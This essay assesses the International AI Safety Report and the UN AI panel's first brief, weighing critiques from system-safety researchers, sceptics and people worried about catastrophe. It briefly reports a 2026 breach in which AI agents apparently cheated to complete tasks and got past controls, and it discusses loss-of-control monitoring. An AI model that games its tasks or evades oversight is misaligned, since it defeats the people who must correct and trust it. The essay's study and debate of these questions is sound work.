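A graded scale would avoid some of this confusion. The Institute for Security and Technology uses warning levels from 0, for normal operation, to 5, for a fundamental compromise of control. It also ran exercises in April and June 2025 in which participants dealt with a loss of control at an AI company, and found that existing monitoring and response lagged well behind what AI could do.

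### Misaligned models or careless companies?

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a failure of the model. In their view, this presents a company's misconduct as a technical mystery and draws attention away from legal liability, which has long made companies careful. They also question why the panel chose this case for its first brief, and they criticise the panel as opaque.

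The choice of words may have legal consequences. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that by early November a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and four individual attorneys general had opened inquiries. It warns that investigators who talk about "rogue" agents may end up helping OpenAI defend itself, because such language hides managers' decisions and the design of the test environment.

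The panel had acknowledged this explanation in the press release, writing that the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. It then called the way training can produce unwanted goals a graver concern. The two sides agree on much of what happened, but of the three factors, Tucker and colleagues emphasise the environment and the panel emphasises the goals.

The critics are right that companies control the environment, but companies also control the training. If OpenAI's methods produced agents that cheat to finish a task, the cheating reflects OpenAI's conduct as well as its models, so calling an agent misaligned need not excuse anyone. Lawyers and specialists in corporate safety could have helped the panel make this connection, and could have helped Bengio's team with the chapter on loss of control.

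### How the two bodies divide the work

Bengio's team narrowed the second report, leaving human rights, fairness and privacy to broader assessments such as the one by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel's preliminary report covers those concerns and groups its findings into seven domains, including education, the economy, democracy and child safety.

But security is one of the seven too, and the panel chose loss of control, a frontier AI subject, for its first brief. Bengio's team has therefore mostly given up the broader subjects, while the UN panel covers both those and the frontier. In its preliminary report, the panel described other assessments as limited by geography, a focus on one sector or a lack of continuity. It did not mention in that passage how it would share the work with the International AI Safety Report.

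Some overlap is useful, because governments have more reason to believe a conclusion if two independent groups examine the same breach and both reach it. But these groups share a chair, two senior advisers and a three-factor framework, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

The panel's next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Bengio's commitment to the older series was less specific. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) reports that he stressed the value of independent scientific assessments and pledged continued support for them at a session in New Delhi on 20 February 2026.

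## Objections from sceptics and from people worried about catastrophe

Few people have published criticism of the reports themselves. Most of the argument is about views the reports describe, such as those on whether AI could escape human control. Refuting one of those views does not in itself show a fault in the reports.

When the interim report came out in May 2024, some journalists treated the experts' disagreement as the main news. Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety* led with it. The Logic's *Bengio's landmark report clocks pace of AI advances, potential risks* called the report the world's "highest-stakes literature review" and said it had found a field moving very fast in an unclear direction.

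Many of the most likely critics were also inside the project. The sceptics Narayanan and Kapoor, and the more worried Hinton and Russell, could send comments to the writers, so they had less need to complain in public. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton and is probably the best-known sceptic, is not listed among the interim report's writers and advisers. But his best-known arguments are about how dangerous AI is rather than how Bengio's teams describe the danger.

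### An objection from system safety

The fullest direct critique, published a week after the first report, belongs to neither camp. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, argues that Bengio's team framed safety too narrowly. Dobbe draws on system safety, a discipline that has dealt with software hazards for decades by studying machines, operators, managers and rules together.

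In this discipline, safety is a property of a whole system, while a single component is reliable if it does what it should. Neither property guarantees the other. Facial recognition software can work perfectly for people who use it to persecute a minority. A weather model can make mistakes without endangering aircraft, because new measurements correct the forecasts and pilots train for sudden changes.

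The first report's glossary partly supports Dobbe's criticism. It defines a system as one or more AI models plus components such as user interfaces and content filters, but not the people who use it. It defines safety as "avoiding harmful outputs", although some of its examples, such as costly malfunctions in high-stakes settings, depend on where people use the system. A ministry that starts from these definitions may look for a better filter before it considers training its staff.

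Another of Dobbe's examples is weaker. He quotes the finding that no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs as a sign that the team confused safety with reliability. But "reliably" describes the method in that sentence, so the finding means only that every known method sometimes fails.

Dobbe also objects to the phrase "unintended harm". The first report's point was that AI can malfunction and hurt people even when its users mean no harm. Dobbe answers that once developers know about a type of malfunction they can foresee it, so they, rather than a layperson who trusted the product, should be responsible. This is a fair correction. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson later made a similar complaint about the UN panel's account of the Hugging Face breach.

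Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. He argues that people can set safety requirements only for a particular use, while developers want a general-purpose model to serve almost any use, including ones they haven't thought of. For many safety-critical jobs, he would choose a simpler system that engineers can understand.

That is good advice for a hospital or a railway, which can decide what to buy. It helps much less against someone who downloads a model to plan an attack, because no responsible operator is there to prevent the harm. In that case, people's safety depends in large part on the model's own refusals.

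The writers can partly answer the wider criticism, since they named system safety approaches in their section on managing risk and discussed competition between companies and how little governments know about companies' models. Dobbe acknowledges this but points out that system safety is missing from the executive summary, the part a minister is most likely to read. In the second report, Bengio and colleagues added the deployment environment to their analysis of loss of control. This brought them closer to Dobbe's position, though his work may not have prompted the change.

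### Present harms and speculative ones

Sceptics often complain that speculative dangers draw attention away from the harms AI already causes. Ali (2025), in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, quotes Kapoor on a "drastic shift" in recent years from evidence-based safety to arguments about speculation and existential risk. Kapoor's remark was not about Bengio's reports, the first of which he called an important evidence-based overview.

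Dobbe comes closer to making the charge directly. He writes that the first report presents a list of risks without discussing whether it is complete or how it was chosen. The project's rules let the Chair choose the risks and did not require him to explain his choice.

By a rough count of chapter headings, the first and second reports cover three risks that lie mostly in the future: biological and chemical attacks, loss of control, and large effects on jobs.

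| | First report | Second report |
|---|---|---|
| Risks with their own chapter | 13 | 8 |
| Mostly about future harm | 3 | 3 |
| Share | 23% | 38% |

The classification is debatable, and counting chapters doesn't account for their length. Still, the criticism is weak when applied to the first report, which had chapters on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. It is stronger for the second report, where the share of future harms rose because the team removed chapters on present harms, not because it added speculation.

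Bengio replies that broader assessments, such as the UN panel's, would cover the subjects he dropped. But a minister who reads only the second report will get a list of dangers that leans more towards the future than the one published a year earlier.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor have developed the most detailed sceptical account of AI's future, and they did not write it as a criticism of the reports. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation of their joint paper and book project, applies the theory of how innovations spread. He separates four stages that people often run together:

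| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Large language models |
| Products and applications | An AI code editor |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation |

A company can improve a model in months, but people still have to build useful products, learn to use them and reorganise their work. Narayanan sees a big gap between models and products, and argues that tests of a model do not show whether a product is useful. On this view, AI's effects on society could arrive slowly even if its test scores rise quickly.

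This suggests an objection to Bengio's reports, although neither man has made it in these words. The chapter on future progress in the first report and the OECD scenarios in the second are mainly about what AI will be able to do. A labour ministry also needs to know how quickly employers will adopt it. The first Key Update looked at the effects of AI's use so far, but the reports gave ministers no scenarios for adoption.

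The account works less well for security. In the Hugging Face breach, the harm came at the first stage, before customers had adopted the model mainly responsible, so slow adoption offered no protection.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast progress, disputes much of the argument. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects six of the argument's theses, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control can manage the risks without alignment. It also rejects the idea that governments can classify some dangers as "speculative risk" and then give them low priority.

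This last dispute matters most for the reports. If speculative risks deserve low priority, a chapter on loss of control takes space from subjects with better evidence. The AI Futures Project has the stronger argument in one respect, because a lack of evidence makes an estimate uncertain without making it low. But anyone can invent a speculative risk, and a report has room for only a few. One reasonable test is whether researchers can say what signs they would expect as the danger grows. Loss of control passes this test better than it did in 2024, since the second report names specific capabilities, tendencies and kinds of access to watch.

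The two sides are also closer on policy than this exchange suggests. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) sets out what they agree on. Both sides accept that alignment is unsolved and that safety can't rely on training alone. They want developers to be transparent, independent auditors to check them, and governments to build the capacity to track AI. They oppose letting AI control critical systems by itself or improve itself without monitoring.

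Bengio's team could have reported that experts on both sides of the disagreement about the danger support independent audits. This would not have broken the ban on recommendations, because it is a finding about what experts think, and it would have been more useful to a minister than another statement that they disagree.

### Critics who helped write the reports

Kapoor also led the first report's section on openly available models, according to Ali, and argued there for judging them by marginal risk, the risk they add. He gives the example of a 2023 class at MIT, which showed that someone could use a language model to help create a bioweapon, although all the information in the exercise was also on Wikipedia.

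Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success with a search engine and a 1.1% chance with a new model. The marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points, even if the model's answers look frightening. This measure can mislead if each new model is compared with the previous one. If ten successive models each add 0.1 points, each release looks harmless, but together they double the attacker's chance from 1% to 2%.

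The first report adopted the idea of marginal risk, so at least one leading sceptic, Kapoor, shaped its text. This weakens any claim that the Chair kept sceptics out, though it doesn't mean that Kapoor endorses the chapter on loss of control.

Kapoor's praise also carries less weight because he contributed to the report and was quoted in an article by his own university. He told Ali that the report showed a global consensus on safety risks among people with "wildly different opinions", and that even setting out where experts disagree is helpful. His claim of consensus overstates how far the contributors agreed.

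His involvement may also have made criticism less visible. A critic who can fix a paragraph in a draft may never publish the objection, and the project keeps reviewers' comments confidential. Outsiders then see few public critics and can't tell whether the writers addressed the objections.

### Do the reports push governments towards regulation?

LeCun has long accused people who warn about extinction of helping those who want to restrict AI research. In 2023, as Business Insider reported, he wrote to Hinton that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" people who want to protect their business by banning open research and open models. He was attacking their public statements, months before Bengio's team began writing the report.

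The charge would be hard to sustain against the first report, which proposed no ban on open models. Kapoor's section also gave readers a reason not to exaggerate the risk of openness. *Safety vs Innovation?* (Daou, 2026) discusses LeCun alongside Bengio and summarises the second report, but it quotes no criticism of that report from LeCun. It mentions his view that current language models are "dumber than a cat" and that scaling alone will not produce human-level intelligence. The first report also covered scepticism about scaling.

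Companies quoted in the trade press did not complain of heavy regulation either. One commenter in Print in the Channel's *Industry Comments to International AI Safety Report 2026* called documentation, monitoring and standardisation increasingly important. This is some evidence that the second report encourages people to want rules, though fairly light ones.

Ciarán Seoighe, who had objected to the interim report's tone, was more relaxed about the first report. He told Silicon Republic that it acknowledged AI's possible benefits but that its purpose was to address the risks. That is probably the best reply to the complaint about tone. A report on risks will make its subject sound dangerous, so readers should know that this was its scope.

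Dobbe mentions a more direct link to regulation in a footnote. While the first report was in progress, Bengio also worked on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, chairing the working group on technical measures against systemic risk. He was therefore helping to draft rules for the EU while helping to assess the evidence for governments that wanted no recommendations. This overlap gives sceptics a better reason for concern than the report's tone does, though it does not show that the first report was biased.

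### Do the contributors lean towards AI safety?

The contributor lists allow only a partial check of this charge. The interim report's advisers included Russell and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, but also Narayanan, the sociologist Alondra Nelson and the human rights lawyer Vidushi Marda. The first report's author list omits Christiano and adds Hinton and Kapoor. Deborah Raji helped write both reports.

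These lists don't show a strong lean. The case for a lean is stronger with the second report, because several of its new writers came from organisations focused on advanced AI. But employers are a rough guide to opinion, and people who work on AI safety disagree widely about how likely a disaster is.

Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, makes a sharper accusation against the UN panel, reporting close links between it and donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. The accusation is not about Bengio's earlier reports, but he co-chairs the panel, and his older project also lacks a set procedure for declaring interests.

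### How many experts are alarmed?

People worried about catastrophe have criticised the reports even less. On LessWrong, a forum where many people expect AI to be extremely dangerous, one member called the interim report a "pretty good summary" and thought it was about as close to a statement of expert consensus as anyone was likely to get. The member also copied out its key points for other readers.

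The International AI Safety Report used "most experts" or "many economists" where agreement was wide, which gives a rough idea of the numbers. It used only "some" and "others" on future loss of control, where the numbers mattered most.

Sceptics can object that this wording makes a small group of alarmists look as large as everyone else, while people worried about catastrophe can object that it makes a widespread fear look marginal. The text doesn't say how many people hold each view, so neither side can use it to show which group the wording favours.

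In May 2023, before Bengio's project began, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that most leading AI experts thought advanced AI could be very dangerous. It cited the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award. Bengio had endorsed a pause on advanced research and Hinton had just left Google to speak freely, while LeCun called people who warned of severe and imminent risk "professional scaremongers". Two of the three supported the post's claim, but three famous people are a poor sample of the field.

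The survey by Grace and colleagues is better evidence, and it suggests that serious concern is neither a fringe view nor clearly a majority one.

In the foreword to the interim report, Bengio wrote that the team had tried to treat disagreement "with intellectual honesty". The report describes the rival views fairly, but critics charge that it gives a misleading impression of who holds them. This is one of the best-supported objections from either camp.

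### Does consensus favour the mildest wording?

A group that has to agree may settle on the statement that worries its members least. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* gives the IPCC as an example. It argues that the IPCC's consensus rule exposed it to pressure from governments that wanted low estimates of risk, and that its reports have historically understated the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of model projections.

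The argument that a need to agree produces mild language fits the IPCC better than Bengio's reports, because governments cannot veto his text and he needs no agreement from companies. Bommasani, who helped write the reports, complains that AI policy has no genuine process for forming a consensus. Needing to agree does not always have that effect either. The UN panel's 40 members had to agree, yet their preliminary report was blunter about human oversight than Bengio's second report.

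Informal pressure could still have softened some of the wording while Bengio was seeking agreement on a draft. An outsider can't tell whether this happened from the published text alone and would need to see the drafts and the comments.

The second report's projection for software tasks proved too cautious, but not necessarily because its wording was negotiated. The projection extended METR's trend, so the caution may have come from the source material. The outside forecasters who were also too cautious did not have to negotiate their wording.

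### Old evidence

Critics say the reports are out of date on publication, and Bengio accepts much of this charge. Work on the first report stopped 55 days before it came out, and OpenAI published its results for o3 during that time. Research Money's *AI systems are getting better as autonomous AI agents pursuing a goal* (2025) reported Bengio's warning that studying what these results meant for safety would be an urgent priority in the following weeks and months.

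The wait between editions matters more than the delay before publication. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's results suggested in November 2026, it grows by about 40% during a 55-day publication delay and about tenfold in a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10). A minister who consults the second report at the end of 2026 is relying on evidence at least a year old, however quickly the report was published.

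Bengio responded by adding the Key Updates, which shorten the wait only for the subjects they cover. Publishing full reports faster would give specialists less time to find mistakes, and even the slower process misses some, such as the experiment misdescribed in the first report.

This objection applies most to the chapters on capabilities, where a sentence about the best score on a test may be wrong within weeks. It applies much less to the analysis of why experts disagree, because explanations, such as why a test can be misleading, may be useful for years.

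### Describing danger without saying what to do

Some people think AI is so dangerous that a neutral report is the wrong response. *The Problem*, an essay by campaigners against building superhuman AI, argues that governments must intervene to halt development. The essay is not aimed at Bengio's reports, but someone who accepts its argument may see a careful survey of the evidence as an excuse to wait.

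The report's text confirms that it recommends no policies, but it is harder to establish whether this causes delay. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* observes that policymakers tend to dismiss existential risk as speculative and moved away from it at the Paris summit in 2025. The first report had come out less than two weeks earlier. Bommasani recounts that J.D. Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

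Including recommendations would probably not have changed that speech. The new American government was already hostile to regulation, and it later declined to back a second report that contained no recommendations either. A report that demanded licences for AI companies might have lost the support of more governments. But the ban on recommendations didn't secure the support of the country whose backing mattered most.

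In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview for the launch of the second report, Bengio said that AI was advancing faster than people's ability to manage its risks, which "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". This is his best reply, because the team supplies the evidence and elected governments are responsible for what they do with it.

Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told US senators that policymakers can't know whether the experts who warn of catastrophe or those who dismiss it are right, so they have to deal with the possible risk anyway. If she is right, uncertainty in a report does not justify doing nothing. It doesn't justify every precaution either, so a minister still has to decide how much to spend.

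### Bengio as Chair and as campaigner

Bengio has the final say over reports that weigh the evidence neutrally, and he also campaigns publicly for his own view of it. Sceptics can suspect him of slanting the reports towards alarm, while people worried about catastrophe can ask why he approves language so much milder than his own.

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, a personal essay, Bengio wrote that he had been chairing the reports for seven months while thinking a great deal about catastrophic risk. He now also runs LawZero, a non-profit he founded in 2025 to build safe and trustworthy advanced AI. It has received 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an AFP story in The Korea Times.

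Bengio's language became stronger after the breach in the summer of 2026. On 23 September, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he said that AI agents had acted "in unacceptably dangerous ways" and that a few companies and countries were taking reckless risks with humanity's fate. That month he also spoke at a UN meeting of officials, executives and researchers, covered by the Manila Times in *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026).

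| Question | Second report, February 2026 | Bengio speaking for himself, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How soon? | Current systems "do not pose immediate loss of control risks" | The dangers are "real and imminent" |
| How likely? | Experts disagree, and the report gives no probability of loss of control | It is "almost certain" that some AIs will get through our defences if capabilities keep growing and nobody solves alignment |
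| What should governments do? | No recommendations | License frontier AI, require liability insurance, and make developers show that a system is safe before they train or deploy it |

The two columns differ, but less than the table suggests. They are seven months apart, and a serious breach occurred in between. "Imminent" in the speech also covers terrorism and the concentration of power, while the report's sentence is only about loss of control. "Almost certain" depends on two conditions. Someone who thought each had an independent 50% chance of being met would get an overall probability of slightly under 25%. Even then, an AI that gets through some defences would not necessarily cause a catastrophe.

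Bengio tries to keep the roles apart. In the Transformer interview he marked some answers as his own and not the Chair's, and in his speech to the Security Council he did not mention either of the bodies he chairs. But he does not always separate them. In 2025 slides for the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU's financial system, he described the first report as covering risks that threaten "the future of humanity". In a talk called *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said that love for his children had turned him towards AI safety, then began his case with a summary of the report. An audience could easily mistake his conclusions for the report's.

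The most useful test is whether the Chair's opinions have influenced the text. The interim report's appeal to the precautionary principle and the later phrase about an "urgent need" for agreement suggest that some may have. But the second report no longer mentions the group of experts who think loss of control is likely, and a Chair who wanted to frighten people would probably have kept that mention.

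The second report's list of chapters is even harder to explain as advocacy by Bengio, because it omits one of his main concerns, the concentration of power. He named it as one of three global threats in his speech, told Business Insider in 2023 that it was probably the second most serious problem, and said at the second report's launch that it got too little attention. None of that report's eight chapters on risks is about it, and the team dropped the first report's chapter on market concentration.

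There is little evidence in the text that the Chair writes his own opinions into it. Subtler influence is harder to rule out, because he chooses the writers and the scope, and readers can't compare the report with one produced under another Chair. His connection to LawZero is also an interest he would normally need to declare, since governments that fear autonomous AI have more reason to fund an alternative such as LawZero's. The first two editions can't have favoured LawZero, because it did not exist yet. The interim report said only that researchers were exploring AI that is "safe by design" and that many problems remained.

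Worried readers have less reason to object to Bengio's restraint. They can read the assessment and listen to the speech, and using a joint report to publish conclusions his co-writers reject would be worse. The greater risk is to the report's reputation. Nichols (2026) reported in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* that he and Hinton signed an open letter in October that also called for companies to make AI breaches public. In November he told CBS News that "we're racing towards huge dangers". A government that dislikes the next report's findings can now say that a campaigner wrote them, whatever the text contains.

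### Attacks from both sides

Criticism from both sides is very weak evidence that a report on a divided subject got the balance right, though people who write about such subjects often take it as a sign that they did. Suppose the real chance of some disaster is 2%, and one report puts it at 2% and another at 20%. Critics who believe the chance is 0.1% will call both reports alarmist, and critics who believe it is 70% will call both complacent, so being criticised from both sides doesn't distinguish the accurate report from the one that is wrong by a factor of ten.

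Suppose, for illustration, that both sides attack 90% of balanced reports and 80% of slanted ones. A reader who initially gave a report a 50% chance of being balanced should raise that only to about 53% on learning that both sides had attacked it (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.53).

The argument also requires both sides to have attacked the reports, but sceptics and people worried about catastrophe mostly attacked each other. Dobbe, who wrote the longest critique of the reports, wants a different understanding of safety and would not be satisfied by an estimate halfway between the optimists' and the pessimists'.

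Approval from people in both camps would be more informative if each camp found its own view fairly described. The evidence for this is slight. Kapoor valued the first report's account of where experts disagree, but he had helped write it. The LessWrong member, a single reader, thought the interim report summed up the field well. Bengio's team could test whether its descriptions are fair by giving each passage on a disputed question to several non-contributors who hold the view it describes, and publishing how many recognise it as their own.
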